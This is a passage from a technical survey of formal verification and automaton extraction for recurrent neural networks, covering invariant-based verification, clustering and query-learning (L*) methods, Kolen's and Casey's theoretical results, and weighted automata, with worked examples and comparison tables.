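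Tran and colleagues also have an approximate version that replaces each split with a triangle, so the number of stars stays at one instead of growing.

Star sets can only over-approximate an LSTM. Glunt and colleagues credit Choi et al. (2025) with extending the sparse star set, a version that uses less memory, to LSTMs. *StarV*, by Tran, Choi and colleagues, describes a tool that uses sparse stars to over-approximate LSTMs and GRUs. They tested it over two steps on networks that classify MNIST digits. The tool verified the most images when it solved linear programs to find the range of each quantity, and the fewest when it used quick estimates and discarded most of the older variables.

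### Invariants

The methods so far compute a new set for every step. An invariant is a statement about the memory that is true at the start and remains true after every update, so one proof by induction covers all the steps. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* uses this idea for ReLU recurrent networks. Its worked example has one unit and inputs between −3 and 3:

$$h_t = \max(0, h_{t-1} + x_t), \qquad h_0 = 0$$

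The invariant is $h_t \le 3t$. It holds at the start, and if $h_{t-1} \le 3(t-1)$, adding an input of at most 3 gives $h_t \le 3t$. This proves that the unit stays below 16 for five steps. The invariant can't prove this for six steps, because six inputs of 3 bring the unit to 18.

The paper's tool, RnnVerify, searches for bounds proportional to time. It loosens a bound if the induction fails, since the bound is then too tight, and tightens it if the induction succeeds but the bound doesn't prove the desired property. When a layer has several memory units, the bound on each can depend on the others, so the tool uses a mixed-integer program to choose the bounds together.

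RnnVerify then replaces the memory units with ordinary inputs restricted to these bounds and adds one input for time. The resulting feedforward network has one more neuron than the original, however long the sequence. On a small network, RnnVerify took 2.5 seconds to check a property over 180 steps, while the unrolling tool had not finished after 24 hours.

On six larger speaker-recognition networks, with sequences of 2 to 20 steps, RnnVerify proved robustness in 1,919 of 2,850 tests. The other 931 were inconclusive. The median test took 5.4 seconds, but one took more than an hour and a half.

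The tool generally proved less on longer sequences, because its bounds keep growing while the actual values usually don't. Suppose the unit in the example kept only half of its memory:

$$h_t = \max(0, 0.5h_{t-1} + x_t)$$

It could then never exceed 6, since $6/2 + 3 = 6$. But the first input can bring it to 3, so the tightest bound proportional to time is still $3t$, or 60 at step 20. The constant bound of 6 is also an invariant and is much tighter for long sequences, but RnnVerify doesn't search for constant bounds.

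The paper leaves LSTMs to future work. Some constant invariants follow directly from their equations, such as the limit of $1/(1-\varphi)$ on a cell state whose forget gate never exceeds $\varphi$. The paper also mentions *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, in which Zhang, Shinn and colleagues compute invariants as polytopes, which can describe how units vary together.

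Tran and colleagues compared RnnVerify with their approximate stars on the same six networks. The table shows how many of the 25 inputs each method proved robust at 20 steps, and the average time in seconds. The "quick" version estimates all ranges without solving linear programs.

| Memory units (first layer, second layer) | RnnVerify | Approximate stars | Quick stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, none | 25 (5.0) | 23 (0.08) | 23 (0.05) |
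| 2, 2 | 25 (8.3) | 9 (92) | 6 (0.28) |
| 4, none | 12 (151) | 25 (0.13) | 24 (0.05) |
| 4, 2 | 15 (14) | 18 (14) | 15 (0.33) |
| 4, 4 | 8 (2.6) | 21 (509) | 12 (0.43) |
| 8, none | 2 (14) | 17 (11) | 9 (0.07) |

The star method proved more cases than RnnVerify on the four larger networks, but it could be slow with two recurrent layers. RnnVerify's perfect scores on the two smallest networks may not be reliable. On the separate small network used for the exact tests, it certified all 25 inputs at every length from 2 to 20, but Tran and colleagues' exact method found changes that altered the answer for 12 of them at 20 steps. RnnVerify still certified all 25 when they raised the limit on changes a hundredfold, to 1.

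The tools may have been checking different properties. RnnVerify's tests checked only whether the second-placed speaker could overtake the first, while Tran and colleagues checked whether any other speaker could. This fits the original experiments, in which the unrolling tool, which is exact, agreed with RnnVerify. But it's hard to see how a network could be robust to changes of 1 even against the second-placed speaker alone, so there may also be an error in RnnVerify's code.

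## Extracting automata by grouping hidden states

An invariant holds for sequences of any length, but it only bounds the network's memory. A finite automaton also works at any length, and it produces a definite output for each string. Since the early 1990s, researchers have extracted automata by grouping a network's hidden states and treating each group as one state of the automaton.

### The procedure

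Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe the steps that most of these methods share:

1. Run the trained network on many strings and record the hidden state after every symbol.
2. Divide the recorded hidden states into groups.
3. For each group and symbol, count which groups the network moves to next.
4. If one symbol leads from a group to several others, keep only the most frequent transition.
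5. Merge automaton states that no future input can tell apart.

The earliest methods divided the state space with a grid. With one cut per unit at 0.5, the hidden state (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) falls into the box labelled 100. The number of boxes doubles with each added unit, so 20 units give more than a million boxes.

Later methods mostly use clustering, often k-means. The user chooses the number of groups, $K$, and the algorithm places $K$ centres. It then assigns each hidden state to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its assigned states, repeating these two steps until the groups stop changing.

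A standard algorithm by John Hopcroft carries out the last step. It starts with two blocks, one of accepting states and one of rejecting states. It splits a block whenever a symbol leads some of its states into one block and the rest elsewhere. The final blocks become the states of the smallest equivalent automaton.

### Parity, with a group that mixes odd and even

Take the outputs of the two ReLU units in the parity network from the start of the report as its hidden state. On bit strings the network visits only three points:

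| Hidden state | Parity so far | After a 0 | After a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) (start) | even | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | odd | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| (2, 1) | even | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

Extraction works with three groups. The first and third rows have the same parity and the same transitions, so the last step merges them and leaves the two-state parity automaton.

The procedure fails with two groups. On long random strings, the network spends half its time at (1, 0) and a quarter at each of the other points. The best k-means solution for $K = 2$ groups (0, 0) with (1, 0) because they are the closest pair, so this group contains both parities. After a 1, the network moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), which is in the same group, but from (1, 0) it moves to (2, 1), which is outside it. The network is at (1, 0) twice as often as at (0, 0), so the procedure keeps only the transition out of the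 group and labels the whole group odd. The resulting automaton agrees with the network on 4 of the 14 strings of one to three bits, which is worse than guessing.

The network is deterministic, so a conflict like this means the group contains hidden states that evolve differently on the same inputs. Splitting the group to separate (0, 0) from (1, 0) restores the table above.

Parity needs only two states, but two groups weren't enough because the two points that should merge are the farthest apart. Wang and colleagues therefore warn against a small $K$. Extra groups take more computation, but the last step removes any redundant ones.

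### The Tomita languages

C. Lee Giles and colleagues introduced the grid method in 1991 and 1992, and Christian Omlin and Giles developed it further in 1996. Most later tests have used seven languages of bit strings that Masaru Tomita proposed in 1982. The table gives the number of states in the smallest automaton for each language, counting any rejecting state that the automaton can never leave.

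| Language | Accepted strings | States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only 1s | 2 |
| 2 | The pair 10, repeated any number of times | 3 |
| 3 | No odd run of 1s followed by an odd run of 0s | 5 |
| 4 | No three 0s in a row | 4 |
| 5 | An even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 |
| 6 | Numbers of 0s and 1s that differ by a multiple of 3 | 3 |
| 7 | A run of 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, any of them possibly empty | 5 |

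Giles and colleagues used second-order networks, in which each input symbol has its own recurrent weight matrix. In 2017, Wang and colleagues trained ten such networks per language on strings of up to 15 symbols. They applied k-means to each network with every $K$ from 3 to 15, which gave 130 extractions per language. The share that produced a perfectly accurate automaton averaged 75 percent, ranging from 50 percent for language 3 to 100 percent for language 1. Many extractions failed because $K$ was too small. Language 3, for example, needs five states, so three or four groups could not be enough.

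Other kinds of network did worse. In *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained five kinds until each was perfect on its training strings. LSTMs and GRUs reached that point fastest, but on languages 5 and 6, only second-order networks and a similar type with multiplicative connections ever yielded a correct automaton. These two languages are hard because changing any one bit of an accepted string produces a string that must be rejected.

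The paper suggests that LSTMs and GRUs may not keep their hidden states far enough apart for k-means to separate them, and that their gates may act as decoders for the overlapping states. Another possible explanation for LSTMs is that clustering only the hidden states misses any information in the cell state that the output gate blocks. Query learning, covered in the next section, avoids the problem by using only the network's outputs.

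Extraction from LSTMs looks better in the fidelity test that Wang and colleagues ran on languages 3, 4 and 7 with four training labels flipped. The table gives fidelity in percent, from one trial each with $K = 20$.

| Network | Language 3 | Language 4 | Language 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Elman | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| Multiplicative | 98 | 69 | 40 |
| GRU | 100 | 99 | 99 |
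| LSTM | 100 | 89 | 100 |

The results omit languages 5 and 6, where extraction from LSTMs had failed. The multiplicative network's low figures rose as $K$ increased towards 30, so they partly reflect the number of groups.

High fidelity on short strings can also hide a mismatch on long ones. In the 2017 experiments, one second-order network for language 4 was right on every short test string but on only 0.8 percent of strings with 200 symbols. Almost every random string of that length contains three 0s in a row, so the network was accepting strings that it should have rejected. The automaton extracted from it was right every time. (The table of results calls these figures errors, but the text treats 1.0 as a perfect score.)

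The automaton's fidelity on the long strings was 0.8 percent, the same as the network's accuracy, so it describes the network very poorly. Wang and colleagues still present such cases as an advantage, because the automaton outperforms the network.

### Kolen's objection

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that these methods can produce an automaton that the network doesn't implement. In automata theory, two states are equivalent only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Extraction instead groups hidden states by distance, and in some networks nearby hidden states move apart as the network reads more input.

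Kolen showed this with a network of three tanh units and no input. Its output was A when the first unit was negative and B otherwise. Kolen started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. After seven steps, some gave A and others gave B. After 50 steps, the points had spread over the whole region that the network visits.

A simpler system from the same paper shows why smaller groups don't help. It doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6 and then 0.2. If we divide the range into thirds, numbers in the lowest third can land in the lowest or the middle third, which is a conflict. If we cut every group in half, each one still leads to two groups, because doubling stretches any interval to twice its length. The splitting that repaired the parity automaton would therefore never end here. An observer who saw only the groups would think the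 system moved at random.

Kolen also argued that the choice of groups can determine how complex a system appears. For example, an observer might check a dot on a spinning wheel at regular intervals and write *r* when it is on the right and *l* when it is on the left. Each turn gives a run of r's and then a run of l's, whose lengths differ by at most one. Recognizing these sequences across wheels of every speed requires comparing two counts, which a finite automaton cannot do but a machine with a stack for memory can. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, the same wheels give three counts to compare, and a stack is no longer enough.

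This second argument is weaker when applied to extraction, because a network trained to accept or reject strings has a fixed output, whereas a wheel has none and the observer has to invent one. If an automaton gives the same answer as the network on every string, dividing the hidden states differently does not change that. The choice of groups does matter for the further claim that the network's hidden states are organized like the automaton. Kolen accepted that the network's dynamics may not matter to someone who wants only the automaton and will discard the network.

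Clear clusters don't show that a network has learned a grammar either. In *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, Kolen (1994) ran untrained two-unit networks with random weights on strings from the Reber grammar, a small artificial grammar used in psychology experiments. Their hidden states already formed clusters. Each symbol's update squeezed the whole state space into a smaller region, so strings with the same last few symbols ended up close together. The last two symbols also determine the state of the Reber grammar, so the clusters matched the grammar without any learning. Parity is a stricter test because it depends on every bit in the string.

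In their 2017 paper, Wang and colleagues tried to answer Kolen by giving the ten networks for each language different random starting states. With a large enough $K$, the starting state made almost no difference to extraction. But they trained each network from its own starting state, so the result doesn't show whether nearby hidden states in a single trained network move apart.

### Casey's theorem

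Mike Casey's 1996 mathematical result bears directly on the objection. In *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) summarize it as showing that a network that robustly learns a regular language (one that a finite automaton can recognize) must organize its state space to correspond to that automaton.

*Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (Casey, 1998) corrects the proof of a corollary, which states that a network with noise in its state can perform only computations that a finite automaton could perform. It acknowledges that the original proof was technically incorrect because it relied on a more general result than the theorem had stated. It then states the theorem in that general form and proves the corollary from it.

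An informal argument shows why noise has this effect. Suppose noise can shift a hidden state by up to 0.1 in any direction. If two hidden states less than 0.2 apart required different answers later, noise could move both to the same point, and the network would get one of them wrong. Hidden states that require different later answers must therefore stay at least 0.2 apart. A tanh unit's values lie between -1 and 1, so a network with one such unit could keep only about ten automaton states separate. The argument requires a bounded state space, and an LSTM's cell state may not be bounded.

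For robust networks, Casey's theorem resolves Kolen's point about divergence because it guarantees that a suitable division into groups exists. It doesn't identify that division, and k-means may still mix the groups. It also doesn't establish that a particular network is robust. The network for language 4, for example, was perfect on short strings but failed on almost all the long ones.

A network can also match an automaton without being robust to noise. The hand-built parity network gives the same output as its automaton on every bit string, but small errors in its hidden state usually persist, so repeated noise would eventually make it fail.

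### Training with noise

Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, made networks robust by adding noise during training. They used Elman networks with 20 tanh units and added the noise before applying tanh. Tanh is steep near 0 and almost flat far from it. At an input of 3, its slope is about 0.01, so a shift of 0.1 in the input changes the output by only about 0.001. The units learned to keep their outputs near -1 or 1, where the noise had little effect. A penalty on the weights pushed the outputs of unneeded units to 0.

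On language 3, only four of the 20 units remained active, and the network used eight of their 16 possible patterns of -1s and 1s. Each pattern was a compact cluster, and each symbol took all the points in a given cluster to the same next cluster. Merging equivalent states left five, the number in the smallest automaton for the language.

In a network trained to add numbers in base 4, six units were active, and their activations formed 14 clusters. Only one of the six fed back into the recurrent layer. Oliva and Lago-Fernández infer that this unit holds the carry, which is all the task requires the network to store.

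They also trained 20 networks per task and ran them on 100 strings of a million symbols. The networks trained with noise stayed at 100 percent accuracy in the results they plot, while an ordinary LSTM began to fail on language 3 after around 300,000 symbols. When they displaced the hidden states at random, the states returned to the centres of their clusters within a few steps.

In these networks, nearby hidden states converge, and the clusters are so compact that the observer has little choice about where to draw the boundaries between them. This answers both of Kolen's arguments, but only for networks trained this way, because an ordinary network for the same language may not have such clusters.

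### How states merge during training

Compact clusters can also form without added noise. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a network with 100 ReLU units to report parity after each bit, using every string of up to ten bits. They extracted an automaton after each pass through the training data. They treated two hidden states as the same when the distance between them was below 1 percent of the hidden states' standard deviation, so they did not have to choose a number of groups.

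The first automata had few states, because small random weights keep the hidden states close together. The automaton then grew into a tree with a separate branch for each training string. Such a tree can fit all the training data but has no transitions for longer strings. As the training error reached zero, branches merged until every transition led to an existing state. The error on longer strings then fell to zero at all lengths at once, including 10,000 bits.

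Van Rossem and Saxe explain the mergers by continuity. Suppose two nearby hidden states require the same outputs and one already produces them. Moving the other towards it improves the other's outputs too, so gradient descent, the usual training method, can pull them together. In their simplified model, two hidden states merge if they require the same outputs after every continuation and

$$C < N G^{\,n-m}$$

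Here $N$ is the number of continuations in the training data, $m$ is the length of the shorter of the two strings, and $n$ is the length of the shortest continuation. $G$ is the factor by which the untrained network's update shrinks distances, and $C$ depends on the type of network. Since $G$ is below 1, the right-hand side is larger for longer strings, so their hidden states merge more easily.

Mergers also require enough data and small enough initial weights. The experiments showed a sharp boundary between networks that fitted the training data but did no better than chance on strings of 100 bits, and networks that got all of those strings right.

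The hidden states merged in 103,460 pairs, and both states in every pair required the same outputs for all continuations. Strings of one to ten bits form about 1.05 million pairs with the same parity, so roughly one in ten of those pairs merged. The final automaton therefore had many redundant states, but Hopcroft's algorithm reduced it to the two-state parity automaton. Networks with tanh units and networks trained on randomly generated automata of up to seven states behaved similarly.

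These mergers can't be the kind of clustering that Kolen found in untrained networks, because grouping strings by their last few bits would have put odd and even strings together. Divergence is harder to exclude, because hidden states within the threshold are not identical. A gap that grew by 1 percent per step would be about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 steps. The correct answers at 10,000 bits make such growth unlikely in this network but don't rule it out. A later section covers interventions on parity networks, which test the network's internal states more directly.

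### Infinite alphabets

An ordinary automaton has a finite alphabet, but many recurrent networks take real numbers as input. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, therefore label transitions with intervals instead of symbols. The user divides the inputs into classes, such as negative and non-negative numbers. The method then builds a tree from recorded runs of the network. It widens each branch's interval to include every input that followed that branch, and gives each node a box that contains the hidden states reached there.

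Finally, the method merges similar nodes. It keeps accepting and rejecting nodes apart and compares the others using

$$1 - \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the centres of their boxes. Nodes merge if this value is below a chosen threshold. The angle ignores length, so boxes centred on (0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.9) count as identical, even if those hidden states lead to different answers later.

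Slimi and colleagues tested the method on the Tomita languages and on new versions that use numbers between -10 and 10 in place of bits. After correcting errors in the code behind their workshop results, they report 100 percent fidelity on all 14 languages. The automata had between one and four states, which matches the table of Tomita languages if the inescapable rejecting states are not counted. This kind of automaton doesn't need those states because it rejects any string for which it has no transition.

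The figures for the original language 6 are puzzling. The network was 99.89 percent accurate, and its three-state automaton had 100 percent fidelity. If this is the correct automaton for the language, its fidelity on the same strings should also be 99.89 percent.

The new languages are also easier than their infinite alphabet makes them seem, because only the sign of each number matters. Dividing the inputs at 0 turns the languages back into ones with two symbols. The automaton always accepts every recorded string that the network accepted, but it may disagree with the network on other strings.

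### Networks trained for extraction

Ginn and colleagues train a network in order to replace it with a transducer, an automaton that writes output as it reads. Their tasks include inflection, such as turning "run" and a tag for the third person singular into "runs". They use Elman networks, partly because of the earlier difficulties with LSTMs. During training, they penalise updates that increase the distance between hidden states, the behaviour Kolen warned about.

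The method then clusters the hidden states with k-means. If the same symbol often leads from one group to two different groups, the method trains a simple classifier to separate the hidden states by destination and splits the group accordingly. A split can create new conflicts in the groups that lead to the one that was split, so the method checks those again.

The table gives the median accuracy on inflection over the 22 languages with published results. OSTIA is an older algorithm that learns transducers directly from examples.

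| Transducer | Median accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written by experts | 95% |
| Extracted from a network | 80% |
| Learned by OSTIA | 8% |

The method did much worse at converting spelling to pronunciation, with accuracy between 6 and 60 percent. The network processes letters from left to right, so it reaches the "c" in "cat" or "cent" before the letter that determines its sound.

Even an accurate transducer can be hard to read. For Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, the extracted transducer and the expert's transducer were both right 86.5 percent of the time, but the extracted one had 280 states compared with 30 in the expert's.

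These percentages measure accuracy, not fidelity. For the training examples, Ginn and colleagues also label the transitions with the correct outputs instead of the network's own. This can make a transducer more accurate than its network but less faithful to it.

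## Extracting automata by querying the network

Query learning builds an automaton by running chosen strings through a network and recording which ones the network accepts, rather than by using the distances between its hidden states. It works for any kind of network and does not require choosing how many groups to divide the hidden states into.

### The L* algorithm

Dana Angluin published the standard algorithm, L*, in 1987. It learns an unknown language by asking a "teacher" two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether a given string is in the language. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct. If it isn't, the teacher must return a counterexample, a string the automaton misclassifies.

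L* keeps the answers in a table. Each row stands for a string read so far, each column for a continuation, and each entry shows whether the string followed by the continuation is in the language. Strings with different rows must lead to different states, because some continuation yields a string in the language for one but not the other. L* assumes that strings with equal rows lead to the same state until a counterexample proves otherwise.

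Mayr (2019), in *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks*, works through an example in which the language is "ab, repeated any number of times". (This is the second Tomita language with letters in place of bits.)

1. L* asks about the empty string, a and b. Only the empty string is in the language.
2. The row for a matches no existing state, so a becomes a second state, and L* asks about its extensions. The string aa is not in the language, but ab is.
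3. L* proposes a two-state automaton. Either letter leads from the accepting state to the rejecting one. From there, b leads back and a changes nothing.
4. The teacher returns bb, which this automaton wrongly accepts.
5. L* adds b, bb and their extensions to the table. The strings a and b have equal rows, yet ab is in the language and bb is not. L* therefore adds "followed by b" as a column, which separates them.

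| String | Alone | Followed by b | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no | 1 (start, accepting) |
| a | no | yes | 2 |
| b | no | no | 3 |
| ab | yes | no | 1 |
| aa, ba, bb, bba, bbb | no | no | 3 |

The table now has three different rows, so the new automaton has three states. The table also gives its transitions. For example, the string a leads to state 2 and the string ab has the same row as state 1, so the letter b leads from state 2 to state 1. This automaton is correct, and the teacher accepts it.

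L* doesn't need many questions. For a language with $m$ states and $k$ letters, and counterexamples of at most $n$ letters, lecture notes from the University of Oxford (2017) give a limit of $m$ equivalence queries and

$$(m + mk)\,m + m \log n$$

membership queries. With ten states, three letters and counterexamples of up to 20 letters, that is about 443 membership queries (taking the logarithm to base 2).

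### A substitute for the equivalence query

A trained network can answer any membership query by running the string, but it can't answer an equivalence query, which concerns infinitely many strings. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) presents a substitute for equivalence queries that uses the network's hidden states.

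Their method keeps a coarse division of the state space, which starts as a single group. It explores the network and the proposed automaton side by side, starting with short strings, and pairs each group with the automaton state that the same string reaches. It stops when it meets either of two conflicts:

- **Different answers.** If the network and the automaton disagree on a string, that string is a counterexample, and L* revises its proposal.
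- **One group, two automaton states.** If two strings reach the same group but different automaton states, some continuation separates those states in the automaton. The method adds this continuation to both strings and runs them through the network. If the network disagrees with the automaton on either one, L* gets a counterexample. Otherwise the network also distinguishes the two strings, so the group is too coarse and the method splits it.

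The parity network, which has the three hidden states (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), shows how the splitting works. L* proposes the correct two-state automaton from its first complete table. The check starts with all the hidden states in one group, so the empty string and the string 1 conflict because they reach different states of the automaton, even and odd. The network rejects one string and accepts the other, as the automaton does, so the method separates (1, 0) from (0, 0). The point (2, 1) is closer to (1, 0) and joins its group. The string 11 then causes another conflict, and a second split leaves three groups and no conflicts.

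Each split uses a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest hidden states on either side. Weiss and colleagues use curved boundaries, while Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud use flat ones. For an LSTM, Weiss and colleagues split the combined space of hidden and cell states, so their method can use information that the output gate keeps out of the hidden state.

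Every counterexample found this way is a real disagreement, and every state of the final automaton reflects a distinction that the network makes on actual strings. But the method can accept a wrong automaton, because it continues exploring only from the first hidden state it finds in each group. Suppose a network has learned the ab language perfectly, and L* proposes the two-state automaton from step 3. If the hidden states after a and b share a group, the method may explore only from a. Both strings lead to the automaton's rejecting state, so no conflict appears and the method never tries bb.

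To make this less likely, Weiss and colleagues made the first split much finer by cutting the space along ten dimensions into up to 1,024 groups. Even so, the method once accepted a two-state automaton for an LSTM trained on a five-state language.

### State counts, times and fidelity

Weiss and colleagues trained a two-layer GRU with 100 units per layer on each of the seven Tomita languages. Their method extracted the correct automaton from each network in under two seconds. Clustering had never produced a correct automaton from a GRU trained on language 5 or 6, although those tests used different networks.

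They also trained 54 GRUs and LSTMs on random languages whose smallest automata had five or ten states, and limited each extraction to 30 seconds. In 36 cases, the method accepted exactly the automaton of the target language. They averaged fidelity over groups of three networks. In 16 of the 18 groups, it was above 99.7 percent at every length tested, up to 1,000 symbols, and in the other two it was between 91 and 94 percent. Some automata were much larger than necessary, with up to 155 states for a ten-state language.

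The older grid method did not finish on the ten-state languages within 1,000 seconds. By then it had often listed more than 60,000 states, and its partial automata covered almost no strings of length 1,000.

Balanced parentheses are harder, because no finite automaton can track unlimited nesting. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on strings of letters and parentheses nested up to 11 deep. For both networks, L* proposed automata that were correct up to some depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. The table compares their method with a version that looked for counterexamples by random sampling, with a limit of 400 seconds for each.

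| Network | Fidelity, hidden-state method | Fidelity, random sampling | Depth, hidden-state method | Depth, random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 99.98% | 87.12% | 8 | 2 |
| LSTM | 99.98% | 94.19% | 8 | 3 |

The fidelity figures are for the training strings. The GRU classified all of its roughly 44,700 training strings correctly, but one of the last counterexamples was a string with unbalanced parentheses that it accepted. Extraction from the LSTM ran out of time while L* was revising the proposed automaton.

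### Errors that the test sets missed

Weiss and colleagues found similar errors in three other networks, each of which had scored 100 percent on at least 20,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings.

| Network and task | Errors found | Last automaton |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, simple email addresses | Accepts 25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net | 134 states, near-random fidelity |
| LSTM, letters with the digits 1 to 5 in order | Accepts aca11 | 118 states, 100% fidelity on training strings |
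| GRU, flat lists in the JSON data format | Accepts lists with misplaced commas and brackets | 441 states, 100% fidelity on training strings |

For the digit task, L* proposed the correct automaton for the language after 9.5 seconds. The method searched for another 85 seconds before it found that the network did not match this automaton. The network accepts aca11, which the automaton rejects because the string contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5.

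The email network showed the limits of the method. L* proposed the 134-state automaton after 178 seconds, received one more counterexample about four seconds later, and then ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what this network had learned. Random sampling found no errors in 400 seconds, and k-means produced an automaton that rejected every string.

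So a large automaton can mean that a network has not learned a simple rule. But L* does not tolerate noise, so a few errors can make it add many states to an otherwise simple automaton. The 441-state automaton matched its network on every string sampled, but it would be very hard to read.

A user who wants to check one property doesn't need a complete automaton. In *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), the property is another automaton, which accepts every string that the network is allowed to accept. When L* proposes an automaton that accepts a forbidden string, the method runs the string through the network. If the network accepts it too, the method has found an error, and if not, L* has a counterexample. This found errors faster than random testing or checking a finished automaton. The proposed automaton's loops often turned one error into a whole family,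 since repeating the part of the string that goes around a loop can give further errors. (Researchers have also used queries to learn temporal-logic formulas, which the next section covers.)

### Random testing with a guarantee

*Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks* (Mayr and Yovine, 2018) replaces the equivalence query with random testing, which needs no access to the hidden states. The method accepts the automaton if it agrees with the network on every string in a large enough sample.

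Suppose the two disagree on more than a share $\epsilon$ of strings. The chance that $r$ independent samples all miss the disagreement is less than

$$(1 - \epsilon)^r < e^{-\epsilon r}$$

L* may run many such tests, and each is another chance to accept a bad automaton by luck. Mayr and Yovine therefore follow Angluin in allowing the $i$th test a failure probability of $\delta / 2^i$, so that the total stays below $\delta$. Solving for the sample size gives

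$$r_i = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\epsilon}\,(i \ln 2 - \ln \delta) \right\rceil$$

For a permitted error of 5 percent and a confidence of 95 percent, $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.05, so the first test needs 74 agreeing strings and the tenth needs 199. Reducing the permitted error to 0.1 percent raises the number for the first test to 3,689. These numbers do not depend on the size of the network.

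The guarantee applies only to strings drawn from the same distribution as the sample. For example, a network might recognize balanced parentheses perfectly, while an automaton allows pairs side by side but never one inside another. On random ten-character strings, with each character drawn evenly from 26 letters and two parentheses, they disagree about once in 4,500 strings. The automaton would pass the 74-string test 98 percent of the time, despite being wrong about every nested string. This is why random sampling did so badly on the parentheses networks.

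Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues, in *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, use conformance testing, in which the proposed automaton guides the choice of test strings. These tests can target states that random strings rarely reach, but they don't provide the same statistical guarantee.

L* may never finish if no finite automaton matches the network. Mayr therefore limits the number of states and the length of the queries. If L* reaches a limit after an automaton has failed its last test, with $k$ disagreements in $r$ strings, Mayr still bounds the error at

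$$\epsilon^* = \frac{1}{r - k}\left(\ln \binom{r}{k} - \ln \delta\right)$$

With three disagreements in 199 strings, this gives a bound of 8.7 percent at 95 percent confidence. A standard exact binomial calculation for a single test gives just under 4 percent, so the bound is quite loose.

Mayr's experiments on LSTMs show how much the extracted automaton can depend on the sample. One LSTM was wrong on 43 percent of its test strings, but the automata extracted from it described its behavior well. Twenty extractions produced six different automata, with 11 to 13 states, and each disagreed with the network on less than 5 percent of strings. Another LSTM, trained on the same language with different data, gave 11 different automata with 4 to 27 states, and each disagreed with the network on at least 5 percent of strings.

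In another experiment, an LSTM learned which sequences of actions are valid on a shopping website. It made about one error in 16,000 test sequences, yet it accepted an invalid sequence in which the customer empties the cart, looks up a product twice and then buys without adding anything. Most of the extracted automata rejected this sequence, so they did not reproduce the network's error, although Mayr presents it as a flaw that extraction helped to reveal.

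### Networks that count

An LSTM can recognize strings of $n$ a's followed by $n$ b's by keeping a count in its cell state, but an automaton needs a separate state for each count. The strings aaa and aaaa can't lead to the same state, because adding bbb completes only aaa. The same argument applies to every other pair of counts, so the full language needs infinitely many states. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) gives the Myhill–Nerode theorem, the general result that a finite automaton for a language exists exactly when strings fall into finitely many classes such that no continuation separates two strings in the same class.

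The ten-unit LSTM at the start of the report classified such strings well up to $n = 256$. An automaton correct up to the same $n$ needs 514 states: 257 to count the a's so far, 256 to count the b's still missing once the b's have begun, and one for strings that have already broken the pattern.

Clustering hidden states would lose most of this count even with the output gate fully open, because the hidden state is then the tanh of the cell state. The tanh is 0.995 for a count of 3 and 0.999 for a count of 4, and its values for counts of 9 and 10 differ by less than a ten-millionth.

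The count also drifts when the forget gate is slightly below 1. If the gate stays at $f$ and each symbol still adds or subtracts exactly 1, the cell state after $n$ a's and $n$ b's is not 0 but

$$-\frac{(1 - f^n)^2}{1 - f} \approx -n^2(1 - f)$$

With $f = 0.9999$, the count is off by about one symbol at $n = 100$. A threshold in the output layer can compensate for some of this drift, but the network eventually makes errors. An automaton that matched the network exactly would have to reproduce those errors as well as the count.

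On a network like this, L* can keep adding states until it runs out of time. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) compare it with KV, another query-learning algorithm. KV needs as many rounds as the automaton has states, while L* needs fewer. But because KV progresses gradually, it is easier to stop early when a network's behaviour is not regular.

### Automata that output numbers

A weighted automaton can keep a count without a separate state for each value. In Marzouk's definition, the state is a vector, each symbol multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix, and the output is a weighted sum of the vector's entries. The automaton resembles a recurrent network that has no nonlinear function and uses a different recurrent matrix for each symbol.

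The usual way to find the matrices starts from a table like the one in L*, but with numbers in place of yes and no. This table is called a Hankel matrix. Take the LSTM counter's output to be the number of a's minus the number of b's:

| String so far | Alone | Followed by a |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 |
| a | 1 | 2 |
| aa | 2 | 3 |
| aaa | 3 | 4 |

No two rows are equal, so L* would need a new state for each. But the row for aa is twice the row for a, minus the row for the empty string, and every later row is also a linear combination of those two rows. The matrix therefore has rank 2, and a weighted automaton with a two-entry state can represent the function.

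To compute its matrices, let $H$ hold the first two rows. Let $H_a$ and $H_b$ hold the outputs when an extra a or b comes between the string and the continuation:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H_a = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H_b = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

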